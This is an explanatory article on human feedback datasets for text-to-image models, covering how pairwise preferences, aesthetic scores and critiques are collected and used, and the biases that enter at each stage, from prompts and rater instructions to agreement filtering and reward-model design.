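# Human feedback datasets for text-to-image models: preferences, aesthetic scores, critiques and their biases

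## What is human feedback on a generated image, and how is it used?

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called a prompt. Human feedback on that image is any record of a person's opinion of it, such as a preference between it and another image, a score, or a written comment. Developers use this feedback to select training images, compare models and train models further, so the raters' tastes and the instructions they were given can influence the images that later models generate.

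### How a model makes a picture

Most of the images people have rated came from diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to an image and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise, has the model predict the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) set out to reduce the computation used by earlier systems, which needed 25 to 1,000 such steps. Its model runs the steps on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels in one pass. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which feed into the model at every step and steer its predictions. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different image on each run, so raters can choose between several images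 made from one prompt.

One setting of this process matters a good deal for feedback. At each step the model can predict the noise twice, once without the prompt (call the result *u*) and once with it (*c*). The software then uses

*u* + *s* × (*c* − *u*),

where *s* is the guidance scale. At *s* = 1 this is just the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and larger values exaggerate whatever difference the prompt makes. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, who introduced the method, showed that it buys better individual images at the price of variety. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports the same trade for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used open model: measures of variety fell as the scale rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

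People tend to prefer images generated with a high guidance scale. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which users generated images and chose between them, and images made at a scale of 9 usually beat those made at a scale of 3. But users saw two images at a time, and a loss of variety only shows across many, so their choices don't show whether they would have been happy with fifty pictures that all looked alike.

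### CLIP and reward models

To learn from human opinions at scale, developers need a model that can process an image and a text together. They usually start with CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for texts and another for images, and both output vectors in the same space. Training takes a batch of *N* matching pairs and raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) of the *N* true pairings, while lowering that of the *N*² − *N* false ones. Afterwards, the similarity between a prompt's vector and an image's vector is a rough measure of how well the image fits the prompt. It does not measure whether people like the image, because CLIP is trained only on which text came with which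 image.

A reward model takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like the image. Its makers train it on human labels. PickScore, the reward model of Kirstain and colleagues, has the same structure as CLIP and computes its score as the inner product of the prompt vector and the image vector, times a constant. Kirstain and colleagues adjusted CLIP's weights on users' choices until the chosen image tended to score higher, which took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. Such training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring image A to image B depends only on the difference between their scores. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started instead from BLIP, a related model of images and text.

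The term "reward model" is used loosely. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues apply it to plain CLIP, which was not trained on ratings, and to an aesthetic predictor that never receives the prompt. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) describes a newer practice of asking a large general-purpose model to judge images without extra training.

### One opinion, recorded four ways

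Take an invented prompt: "a baker holding three loaves in front of a blue door". Image A has warm light and a pleasing composition, but the baker holds two loaves. Image B has the three loaves, flat light, and a left hand with six fingers. A rater looks at both and likes A better. Her opinion might reach a dataset in any of these forms:

| Form | What the dataset holds |
|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | A preferred to B |
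| Aesthetic scores | A: 7 out of 10; B: 5 out of 10 |
| Critique | "Lovely warm light in A, and a good face, but he has two loaves, not three. B gets the count right. Its light is flat and the left hand has six fingers. Give A another loaf." |
| Itemised feedback | A: no faulty regions; unmet word "three"; technical quality 5/5, match to prompt 3/5, beauty 5/5. B: faulty region at left hand; no unmet words; technical quality 2/5, match to prompt 5/5, beauty 2/5 |

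The pairwise preference records which of the two images the rater preferred for this prompt. It omits how much she preferred it, that both images are flawed and, most importantly, why she chose it. Training on this one record pushes a model towards warm light, five fingers and two loaves, and nothing in the record distinguishes the push she intended from the one she would have objected to. A model can learn the difference only from many other pairs in which these features don't always occur together.

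Scores show how far apart two images are rated as well as which is rated higher. They also let a developer compare images made for different prompts, such as the baker and a harbour scene. But people use the scale differently, so one rater's 7 may be another's 5. Raters giving aesthetic scores often don't see the prompt, in which case the missing loaf cannot affect the score.

A critique records the rater's reasons and, in this case, how to fix the image, but critiques are hard to average or compare. What a critique leaves out is also ambiguous. Our rater did not mention the blue door, but she may not have looked at it. Someone also has to convert the prose into a form that a training program can use. *Mismatch Quest* (2023) started with three human-written descriptions of how each image departed from its text, used a language model to merge them into one statement, and used a second model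 to mark the mismatches on the image. Three human checkers unanimously judged the result correct in 66% of cases, and only those went into the final set.

Itemised feedback records where a fault is and keeps separate qualities apart. It loses anything the form has no field for, and without an overall rating it doesn't show how much a missing object matters relative to good lighting. It is also slower than a pairwise choice, which takes one click in a web app. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, had three people mark up each of about 18,000 images, which took around 3,000 hours, or a little over three minutes per person per image.

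A developer can reduce itemised feedback to a choice between images but cannot recover the details from that choice. Even so, developers often discard the details. Xu and colleagues had raters score every image from 1 to 7 on three scales, tick boxes for problems such as malformed bodies, and then rank the four to nine images for each prompt, but they trained their reward model only on the rankings.

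### Beauty, technical quality and faithfulness

The baker example separates three qualities that the literature often conflates. Beauty is how much people enjoy looking at the image. Technical quality is the absence of rendering faults, such as the sixth finger, a melted chair or garbled lettering. Faithfulness is whether the image shows what the prompt asked for. In *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation*, Hartwig, Engel and colleagues separate faithfulness from what they call general quality, and point out that a photorealistic image can ignore its prompt while a faithful one can look artificial. Their general quality still combines beauty and technical quality, but A and B show why it is useful to separate them.

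These categories overlap somewhat. Liang and colleagues told their raters to count an extra limb as a fault unless the prompt specifies it, so even technical quality sometimes depends on the text. But a rating scale can blur the categories far more than necessary. Xu and colleagues asked for a "fidelity" score, where a 7 meant an image that was free of errors, beautiful and coordinated. They also told raters that, for most tasks, fidelity and harmlessness outweigh the match to the text, unless one image matches clearly better and is only slightly worse otherwise. A rater who chooses the pretty image with two loaves may therefore be expressing her own taste or just following this rule.

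There is some evidence that this blurring affects the models trained on these labels. Liang and colleagues compared PickScore with their raters' separate scores and found a correlation of 0.35 with faithfulness, 0.13 with beauty and 0.01 with technical quality. The test is somewhat unfair, since PickScore learned to rank images made for the same prompt and the comparison ran across many prompts. Still, when they trained a CLIP model on the separate scores, its correlation with technical quality reached 0.39. This suggests that CLIP's architecture can detect malformed hands to some degree if the labels single them out. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore, compared with plain CLIP, often favoured the more attractive image, sometimes even when it matched the prompt less closely.

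### What developers do with the labels

Developers first filter the training data by scoring a large pool of candidate images and dropping those with low scores. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a pool of 0.6 billion images scored by an in-house aesthetic model, whose design borrows from pairwise preferences. Some recent pipelines assess different qualities separately. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) uses an aesthetic model for visual appeal and a separate check for heavy compression. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) used a general vision-language model to assess images. The filter first removed images with illegible or missing text, then those scoring under 60 out of 100 for following the prompt, and kept the top 70% of the remainder by aesthetic score. No person rates images at that stage, so any human taste in the filter comes from whatever shaped the vision-language model.

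A second use is ranking models against each other. People can do this directly by voting, and leaderboards turn their votes into Elo ratings, a system also used in chess, in which each win or loss moves a model's rating up or down. A reward model is a cheaper substitute for these votes. Xu and colleagues ranked six image models by hand on 100 prompts, and the average scores from their reward model, ImageReward, put the six in the same order. CLIP's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. The correlation was only 0.09 for FID, the standard statistical measure, which compares a batch of generated images with real photographs and ignores prompts. These results should be discounted slightly because there were only six models, the researchers did the ranking themselves, and FID was tested on photograph captions rather than the users' prompts. On those captions, ImageReward's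 correlation fell to 0.77.

Developers can also use scores without changing the model, by generating several images for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues varied the starting noise and the wording around the prompt, and raters preferred the image PickScore ranked highest to the model's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. They preferred it to the image selected by an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt 85.1% of the time. Xu and colleagues note that this method takes more computation, and some of the images they display were each selected from 64.

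Preference fine-tuning moves that work into training, by changing the model so that its first attempt scores well. *SAIL* (2026) distinguishes two routes. The first uses a reward model. In the method of Xu and colleagues, for example, the software denoises an image almost to the end, scores the predicted result, and adjusts the image model's weights to raise the score. The second, which Diffusion-DPO uses, trains the image model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. When developers use reinforcement learning with a reward model, the objective usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains. Developers can also combine several rewards. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains two recent models, FLUX.2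 [dev] and Ideogram 4, with one reward for preference and another for faithfulness, then adds rewards in a second round to discourage the tricks for scoring well that the model learned in the first.

The harm from a flawed score depends on how the score is used. In a ranking, it misleads readers. When it is used to pick from several images, the result is at worst a poor choice among images the model would have made anyway. Filtering training data or fine-tuning with a flawed score changes the model's weights, which affects everyone who uses the model afterwards.

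### From a prompt to a fine-tuned model

Put together, the usual path looks like this:

prompt source → generated images → raters → labels → reward model → fine-tuned model

Bias can enter at every stage of collecting and using feedback. Abdel Magid and colleagues identify most of the sources: the prompts, the models that generate the images, the people who judge them, and the design and training of the reward model.

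People can give feedback only on the subjects in the prompts and the images the generators produce. Liang and colleagues found that only about 10% of the images in their source collection were free of visible faults, so many comparisons in that collection must have been between two defective images.

Raters bring their own tastes and backgrounds, and often have to infer from a few words what the prompt's writer had in mind. When Kirstain and colleagues asked other people to guess which image a prompt's writer had chosen, their guesses were right 68.0% of the time, against 56.8% for random guessing. Raters also pay uneven attention to different parts of an image. In Liang and colleagues' study, they marked faces and hands more often than the faults there warranted.

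The final label also depends on the form, the instructions (such as the rule that put fidelity above the prompt), and how the dataset's makers combine several raters' answers. Liang and colleagues averaged three people's scores and took a majority vote on which prompt words the image failed to match. If only one of the three raters notices that the image gets the word "three" wrong, the final label records no error for that word.

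The reward model then starts from CLIP or a similar model, so it inherits associations between words and pictures from web data, independent of the raters' choices. Fine-tuning comes last and pushes the image model towards anything that raises the reward model's score, whether or not raters cared about it. Sometimes the images that raters judge come from a model that has already been fine-tuned. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, one of the generators behind the choices that trained PickScore, was a fine-tuned version of an earlier Stable Diffusion model.

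## How were the pairwise preference datasets collected?

Pairwise preferences can come from users choosing between images generated for their own prompts, or from paid raters comparing images generated for someone else's prompt. Paid raters have to guess what the user had in mind, but they usually follow written instructions, so researchers can check what criteria they were told to use.

Two of the six main datasets consist of users' own choices. Wu, Sun and colleagues (*Human Preference Score*, 2023) built the Human Preference Dataset (HPD v1) from the chat logs of an image-making bot, and Kirstain and colleagues collected Pick-a-Pic through their web app. Xu and colleagues hired annotators for ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind their reward model, as did Wu, Hao and colleagues (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023) for HPD v2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference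 for Text-to-Image Generation*, 2024) used a crowdsourced team for the Multi-dimensional Human Preference dataset (MHP). For HPDv3, Ma, Shui and colleagues (*HPSv3*, 2025) had panels of annotators judge most of the pairs and took the rest from the choices of users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator.

The counts here are the ones in each dataset's own paper.

| Dataset | Who judged | Instruction | What made the images | Labels |
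|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 | 2,659 users of a chat bot | None; users picked an image to refine | Stable Diffusion | 25,205 choices, mostly one image out of four |
| ImageRewardDB | Annotators hired through a company | Rate each image, then rank them; fidelity and harmlessness usually outweigh the match to the prompt | Stable Diffusion | 136,892 pairs from rankings for 8,878 prompts |
| Pick-a-Pic v1 | 4,375 users of a web app | Pick the preferred image or a tie | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, variants of Stable Diffusion XL | 583,747 training pairs |
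| HPD v2 | 50 contractors, with 7 more as checkers | Rank by appeal; let the prompt decide when images are about equally appealing | Nine models, plus photographs | 798,090 pairs from 111,515 rankings |
| MHP | 170 crowd workers, with 28 more as inspectors | Score both images from 1 to 5 on beauty, detail, match to the prompt, and overall | Nine models | 918,315 pairs, three annotators each |
| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair; Midjourney users for some pairs | Pick the preferred image, weighing several qualities and not only the match to the prompt | 16 models including Midjourney, plus photographs | 1.17 million pairs |

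### Choices that users made for themselves

Wu and colleagues built HPD v1 from the chat history of the Stable Foundation server on Discord, a chat platform. Anyone there could send a prompt to a bot and get several images back. A user who liked one of them sent it back with the prompt, not knowing that this would label the data, and the bot returned refined versions. The researchers extracted every exchange that followed this pattern. They left out images that the bot had made from another image, since users might have uploaded private pictures.

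These choices are sincere, but users were picking the image most worth refining, and a rough picture with the right composition can be a better starting point than a polished one with the wrong subject. The bot made four images for 23,722 of the 25,205 prompts and two or three for the rest. Pairing each user's pick with every other image in its group gives 73,602 ordered pairs, but the choices don't show how the rejected images compare with each other.

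Pick-a-Pic asks about preference directly, and its interface works as follows:

1. The user types a prompt, and the app shows two images made from it.
2. She picks the one she prefers, or chooses a tie if she has no strong preference.
3. The app replaces the rejected image with a new one and leaves the winner on the screen.
4. She chooses again, and the process repeats until she edits or clears the prompt.

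In a pilot, Kirstain and colleagues also tried showing users either four images or two, without allowing ties. Showing two images and allowing ties kept users more engaged and led to better agreement between raters. They recruited through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, required a Gmail or Discord login, and banned people who clicked implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app. They limited each user to 1,000 choices and raised this limit from time to time. The app included no guidance on how to weigh an image's beauty against its match to the prompt.

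Keeping the winner on the screen makes the app pleasant to use, because the user can always see her best image so far. It also makes the labels depend on one another. Suppose a user prefers image A to B, then to C and to D, and finally prefers E to A. All four labels involve A, so if A happened to come out with unusually good light, all four partly reflect that accident. The later pairs are also not random draws from the generator, since one image has already won at least one round and the other is new.

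The labels also cluster by person and prompt. The 583,747 training examples come from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users, which is about 16 examples per prompt and 133 per user. Each user's examples reflect that person's tastes, so an analysis that treated the examples as independent would greatly overstate the certainty of its results. The clustering by prompt is also stronger than the average suggests. Comparing HPD v2 with earlier datasets, Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic examples use prompts that occur more than 50 times, and that these make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. This is about 1,800 prompts, with an average of about 115 examples each.

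To account for the clustering, Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore with less weight on examples whose prompts occurred more often. This weighting doesn't correct for heavy users who write many prompts. For evaluation, they drew 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, kept one example per prompt, and split these into 500 for validation and 500 for testing. The test examples are therefore close to independent, although there are few of them.

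Pick-a-Pic has two versions, and the name without a number could mean either. By the time of the paper, the app had logged 968,965 choices from 6,394 users on 66,798 prompts, but the experiments used v1, an earlier, filtered snapshot. The second version has more than a million examples. Later developers have kept using the data. Ma and colleagues, for example, trained their 2025 reward model, HPSv3, on 1.5 million pairs, including 350,000 randomly selected from Pick-a-Pic. Those pairs make up almost a quarter of the model's training data, and their images come from generators of 2022 and 2023.

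### Choices as votes

Pick-a-Pic's images come from several models, so its users' choices can also be used to rank those models, as in a public image arena. Kirstain and colleagues used about 14,000 choices on the test prompts to compute Elo ratings for four models at various guidance scales, 45 combinations in all. Because Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches, they averaged the ratings over 50 random orders. They then recomputed the ratings using reward models' scores to pick the winners. The ratings based on PickScore had a correlation of 0.79 with those based on users' choices, compared with 0.31 for plain CLIP.

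Elo treats every vote as a separate match, but in Pick-a-Pic the winning image stays for the next comparison. One very good image can therefore win five matches in a row for its model, where an arena that shows two new images each time would count it once. With many users, this probably evens out between models whose ratings are far apart, but it is a reason for caution about small gaps.

For training on votes, the prompt and the two images matter much more than the leaderboard. A leaderboard rating shows that one model tends to beat another, but not whether voters preferred its better-drawn hands or its warmer colours. When votes are released with the images, researchers can at least look for what the winners have in common.

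### How predictable are users' choices?

PickScore predicted the user's choice 70.5% of the time, slightly more often than Kirstain and colleagues' outside judges (68.0%). Chance was 56.8%, which is above 50% because of ties. A prediction earns a full point if it matches the user's label, half a point if exactly one of the two is a tie, and nothing otherwise. Always answering "tie" therefore scores 50% plus half the share of ties, so 56.8% would fit a test set in which 68 of the 500 labels are ties. The aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, also scored exactly 56.8%. Each model used the tie threshold that worked best for it on the validation set, so the aesthetic predictor probably did best by calling every pair a tie.

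Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result "superhuman" because it predicted users' choices better than human annotators did. The annotators were the researchers' own friends and colleagues, whom the paper describes as expert annotators. They saw the prompt and the two images but didn't know what the user had in mind. Someone who types "female portrait photo", for example, may want a passport picture or a film still. PickScore is therefore better than an outsider at guessing what a user wanted, but it can't be better than the user, whose choice counts as correct by definition.

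It isn't surprising that a model can do this, because PickScore was trained on hundreds of thousands of choices by the same kind of people and can learn what they tend to like on average, while the outsider mostly relies on her own taste. HPD v1 shows the same pattern. People correctly guessed which image the Discord user had picked 42.0% of the time, and the model that Wu and colleagues trained on other users' picks was right 43.5% of the time, compared with 26.1% by chance.

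The margin on Pick-a-Pic is also thin, at 2.5 percentage points, or about 12 of the 500 examples. Each of the two scores has a sampling error of around 2 points. The paper gives a much smaller spread for PickScore (0.142), but that is the variation across three training runs tested on the same 500 examples. It would be safer to call PickScore "about as good as an outsider" than "superhuman".

It is less clear what the modest score of 68.0% means for the labels. Kirstain and colleagues take it as a reason to collect choices from real users, because outsiders cannot reconstruct those users' intent. But a user who clicks carelessly, or who would choose differently tomorrow, is equally hard to predict. Showing users some of their own pairs again and counting how often they make the same choice would separate the two explanations. Without that test, nobody knows how far below 100% the highest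 possible accuracy for any model is.

### Paid raters and their instructions

Paid raters have no intent of their own to judge images against, so researchers have to give them a standard. For ImageRewardDB, Xu and colleagues had candidates study a document with examples and take a test, and rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and the other annotators. Inspectors later checked each annotation. The raters read machine translations of the prompts into Chinese, and the researchers told them in the document to search the web for artists and references they did not recognise. They did not have to work out a part of a prompt if they thought it would not affect the score.

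The ranking screen also affected the labels. Raters had up to nine images to place in five slots, each of which held at most two. A rater with nine images therefore had to leave at least four pairs tied, so at most 32 of the 36 possible pairs could have a winner. A tie may mean only that the rater ran out of slots. The system also rejected any ranking that contradicted the scores the rater had already given, so the scores are not an independent check on the rankings.

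For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues asked raters to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", which combines two different criteria. Raters were told to put the more attractive and better-rendered image first even if the other matched the prompt better, and to use the prompt to decide only when the images were about equally appealing. In one example, for a cat with two horns, they were told to prefer an image with elf ears in place of the horns, because the image with actual horns was blurred and malformed.

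The HPD v2 paper's comparison table lists the annotators as "Expert", but the text describes them as average people with no special training in art. Each candidate ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and 61% were hired. Candidates who often disagreed with the checkers could still pass if they explained their choices well. That rule is sensible for measuring taste but makes it harder to get consistent labels.

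HPDv3's guideline, a single short paragraph, tells annotators to weigh fine detail, artistry, beauty and the text together when picking the image they prefer, and not to consider only how well the image fits the text. The paper by Ma and colleagues also lists match to the prompt, beauty and coherence as the three criteria, without ranking them.

The instructions for all three of these datasets somewhat limit how much the prompt counts. Pick-a-Pic's users had no such rule, so instructions cannot explain why PickScore tends to score attractive images higher. Either the users prefer more attractive images, or their prompts didn't say exactly what they wanted.

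MHP avoids the conflict by asking separate questions. Annotators score both images from 1 to 5 for beauty, for detail (which includes distorted hands and faces), for the match to the prompt, and overall. Zhang and colleagues then convert each pair of scores to 1 for the higher image and 0 for the lower, or 0.5 each for a tie, and average over the three annotators. This discards the size of the gap, so a 5 against a 1 gets the same label as a 3 against a 2. It keeps some of the disagreement between annotators, because a two-to-one split becomes 0.67 and a unanimous verdict becomes 1.

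### What the totals count

The large sizes advertised for these datasets are counts of different things. HPD v2 is a good example because its paper gives all the information needed to work through the count.

In the training part, one annotator ranked the four images in each of 107,515 groups. Four images make six pairs, so

107,515 × 6 = 645,090 pairs.

The test part has 400 groups, each ranked by ten annotators. In 300 of them there are nine images, which make 36 pairs. The other 100 groups use captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and include the original photograph as a tenth image, which makes 45 pairs. So

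(300 × 36 + 100 × 45) × 10 = 153,000 pairs,

and 645,090 + 153,000 = 798,090, the headline figure.

The dataset contains 107,515 × 4 + 300 × 9 + 100 × 10 = 433,760 images, which the abstract mistakenly calls "pairs of images". There are 660,390 distinct pairs, or 798,090 if each test pair is counted ten times. The datasheet at the end of the paper swaps two digits of the larger total and gives it as 789,090.

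The number of separate judgements is smaller still, at 107,515 rankings in the training part and 4,000 in the test part. Six pairs from one ranking of four images hold less information than six pairs judged one at a time. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A is placed above C without a direct comparison. Four images can be ranked in only 24 orders, while six independent choices have 64 possible outcomes. One careless ranking also corrupts several pairs at once. The pairs in ImageRewardDB, about 15 per prompt, also come from rankings and have the same limitations.

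MHP's total, by contrast, is too low. Its abstract reports 918,315 preference choices, but that is the number of image pairs. Three annotators answered four questions about each pair, which makes about 11 million comparisons. The images are also skewed toward Kolors, an in-house model at Kuaishou, where Zhang and colleagues work. Kolors generated 211,707 of the 607,541 images, over a third.

Papers sometimes describe each other's datasets incorrectly. The comparison table in the MHP paper lists 583,747 images for Pick-a-Pic and 136,892 for ImageRewardDB, but both figures are numbers of comparisons. It lists 98,807 ratings for HPD v1, but that is the number of images; users made 25,205 choices, about a quarter as many. The table also lists six models as the source of ImageRewardDB's images. The training images actually came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion output,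 and Xu and colleagues compared six models to test the finished reward model.

### How often do raters agree?

Two ImageRewardDB annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, and two of the researchers agreed on 71.2%. Two HPD v2 raters agreed on 78.1%. Much of the gap between the datasets comes from differences in their images, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that HPD v2 had better raters or clearer instructions.

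Wu and colleagues break down rater agreement on HPD v2 by the pair of models that made the images. Raters agree 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a weaker model, and 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0. The second figure nearly matches the agreement rate for ImageRewardDB, whose images all come from Stable Diffusion. The two groups of raters therefore seem about equally consistent when comparing images of similar quality.

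An agreement rate therefore depends on the pairs as much as on the people judging them. A dataset's makers can raise it by including images from bad generators, and it will tend to fall as models improve and obvious failures disappear. The choice of pairs also affects how useful the labels are, because a pair that 93% of people would judge the same way mostly teaches a reward model to recognise broken images.

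Ma and colleagues claim better agreement for HPDv3, with an average "convergence" of 76.5% against 59.9% for HPD v2. The HPD v2 paper reports 78.1%, so convergence must be a different measure, which they define only loosely as agreement among annotators on a pair. Some of the improvement probably comes from easy comparisons, because HPDv3 also pairs images from recent models with images from GLIDE and early Stable Diffusion versions and with selected high-quality photographs.

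Xu and colleagues took ImageRewardDB's 466 test prompts from annotators who agreed more closely with the researchers, so a reward model's accuracy on that test partly measures how well it predicts the preferences of people who share the researchers' view of a good image.

### HPDv3's rater test and agreement filter

HPDv3 selects most strongly for agreement, screening first the annotators and then the pairs. For the annotator screening, 20 professional artists judged 600 pairs, with 80% convergence. Each candidate then judged 20 of these pairs, chosen at random, and had to match the artists on at least 16.

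This test works well against people who click at random, since someone guessing would pass about 6 times in 1,000. It also excludes many people whose taste differs from the artists'. Someone who agrees with the artists' verdict on 70% of pairs, well above chance, would pass less than a quarter of the time. If the 80% means that a typical artist agreed with the group's verdict on four pairs in five, even a typical artist would fail more than a third of the time.

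Nine to nineteen annotators then judged each pair, and only pairs with high agreement went into training. The paper gives the threshold as 90% in some places and 95% in others, and does not make clear what the percentage measures. If it is the share of annotators who agreed, 95% would require a unanimous vote, because 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%. Yet one worked example has a "confidence" of 0.98 with eight of nine annotators in agreement. Some formula must turn votes into confidence, perhaps by giving more weight to annotators who have done well before, but only one of the nine in that example had a measured capability score.

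Ma and colleagues also filtered existing annotations from HPD v2. They trained a separate model on a hand-picked "golden" set, used it to select pairs, and randomly drew 250,000 of those to train HPSv3. Each HPD v2 training label comes from one person, so the model's output determined which people's choices were kept. They also included Midjourney users' choices, which no panel had judged.

The objection to filtering by agreement is that disagreement carries information. If a panel splits six to five over two portraits, some annotators may have been careless, but people may also just like different portraits. Filtering removes such pairs from the panel data, so a reward model learns from pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. It still has to score contested pairs, but it can't learn from the data that they are contested. The HPD v2 figures suggest that the removed pairs are mostly those between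 images of similar quality, which are the comparisons a developer with a good model needs most.

Ma and colleagues filter their data because annotators make mistakes, and a model that treats every label as equally certain will learn those mistakes, especially on hard pairs. The concern is fair, since the fastest answers in the two examples they print took about one second, which is hardly enough time to read a prompt and compare two pictures. They can catch such errors because nine or more people label each pair, which isn't possible in HPD v2's training data, where only one person rated each group.

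But HPSv3's own results are an argument for keeping pairs with conflicting labels. In addition to the filtering, the model estimates how uncertain each of its scores is. Compared with an otherwise identical model that gives a single score, this raised accuracy from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3's test pairs and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's. The gain is larger on Pick-a-Pic, where nobody had removed the hard cases, as one would expect if a model can cope with conflicting labels when it has a way to represent them. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the filter, so it is unclear how much filtering helped or hurt HPSv3.

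The other datasets keep more of the disagreement, though none makes it easy to study. MHP's averages preserve a two-to-one split but don't show whether the same people were always in the minority. HPD v2's test set has ten rankings for each group, which Wu and colleagues collected partly so that others could study how preferences vary. But they did not record which annotator made which choice, and they say it is usually hard to tell noise from a real difference in taste. To separate the two, a researcher needs every vote on a pair and an anonymous identifier for each voter, to see whether the same people keep taking the same side.

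## Where do aesthetic scores come from, and what do they measure?

Aesthetic scores don't depend on a prompt, so developers can use a model to predict them for billions of web images that have no prompt. Christoph Schuhmann built the best-known of these models, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, for LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. He wanted to find attractive images in LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.86 billion captioned images from the web. The first version of Stable Diffusion learned from the images the predictor selected.

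Researchers still use the predictor four years later. *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (October 2026) uses the predictor's average score to check that matching a user's taste has not made the images visibly worse.

*LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the score as a prediction of how people would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" But most of the training images come from photography contests, where voters judged entries on a set theme.

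### Three sets of ratings

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces the predictor's training data to three datasets and counts the images and ratings in each.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with ratings | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Kind of image | Contest photographs | AI-generated images | Logos from LAION-5B |
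| Raters | Members of a photography site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Ratings per image (mean) | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Ratings per image (median) | 201 | 1 | 1 |

Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (*AVA*, 2012) collected the Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) dataset from DPChallenge, a website where members enter photographs into themed contests and vote on each other's entries from 1 to 10. The photographs come from 1,447 contests, and each photograph has between 78 and 549 votes.

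This was a big improvement on earlier datasets. Photo.net, for example, had 3,581 photographs, some with only two scores. Over 30% of the photographs had decorative borders added by their owners, and Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin (*Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*, 2014) noticed that bordered photographs tended to score highly. A model trained on Photo.net could have learned to reward borders. Members also scored originality separately from beauty, but the two scores were so similar that later researchers ignored the originality score.

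*Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* (SAC) came a decade later. John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, ran a Discord bot that generated images from volunteers' prompts and let them rate the results. Biderman's page on the dataset lists over 238,000 images and 176,000 ratings. Taylor and colleagues found ratings for only 146,372 images, so more than a third apparently have none.

Fifty people gave 87.4% of SAC's ratings, averaging roughly 3,100 each, while the other 244 averaged about 90. According to the dataset's documentation, the participants were mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts who liked fantasy and "nerdy" subjects and probably lived in the United States and Europe.

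LAION collected the third set, LAION-Logos, to help the predictor better judge images containing text. Its 18 raters gave about 2,200 ratings each. Taylor and colleagues struggled to find this dataset and eventually located it through an unlisted video that Schuhmann had posted on LAION's Discord server.

AVA supplies over 99% of the individual votes in the three datasets but only about 60% of the training images. SAC supplies 34% and LAION-Logos 6%. The predictor learns from one average score per image, and Schuhmann included each dataset once, so a photograph that 200 people rated has the same weight in training as a generated image that one volunteer rated.

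### From a CLIP vector to a score

The predictor never processes pixels directly. Its code, which IQA-PyTorch (*Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*) includes in a library of image-quality measures, works in three steps:

1. A version of CLIP called ViT-L/14 converts the image into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. The software scales this vector to length one, so that only its direction matters.
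3. Five layers convert the vector into 1,024 numbers, then 128, 64, 16 and finally one, which is the score.

A neural network normally applies a nonlinear function between its layers, which lets it learn exceptions and combinations. In this code those functions are switched off. A chain of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, so the whole network reduces to

score = *w* · *v* + *b*,

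where *v* is the CLIP vector, *w* is a fixed list of 768 weights and *b* is a constant. The network stores about 928,000 parameters, but 769 numbers would give the same scores.

Each component of the CLIP vector therefore has the same weight in every image's score. Suppose visible grain usually goes with low ratings. The predictor can treat grain as a fault in a product photograph and as part of the appeal of a film photograph only to the extent that CLIP's vector already separates the two cases. If the vectors of realistic landscapes happen to point partly in the direction of *w*, that raises the score of even a dull landscape.

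Schuhmann also tried nonlinear networks, some of which predicted the ratings with slightly lower error. He chose the linear version because he thought its ranking of LAION-5B looked best. Taylor and colleagues found that he also chose the mix of datasets by his own taste. The published score therefore reflects his judgement of the rankings as well as the raters' judgements of the images.

### Cut-offs and versions

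Schuhmann ran the second version of the predictor, V2, on the 2.37 billion LAION-5B images with English captions and published subsets at six cut-offs.

| Minimum score | Images | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.026% |

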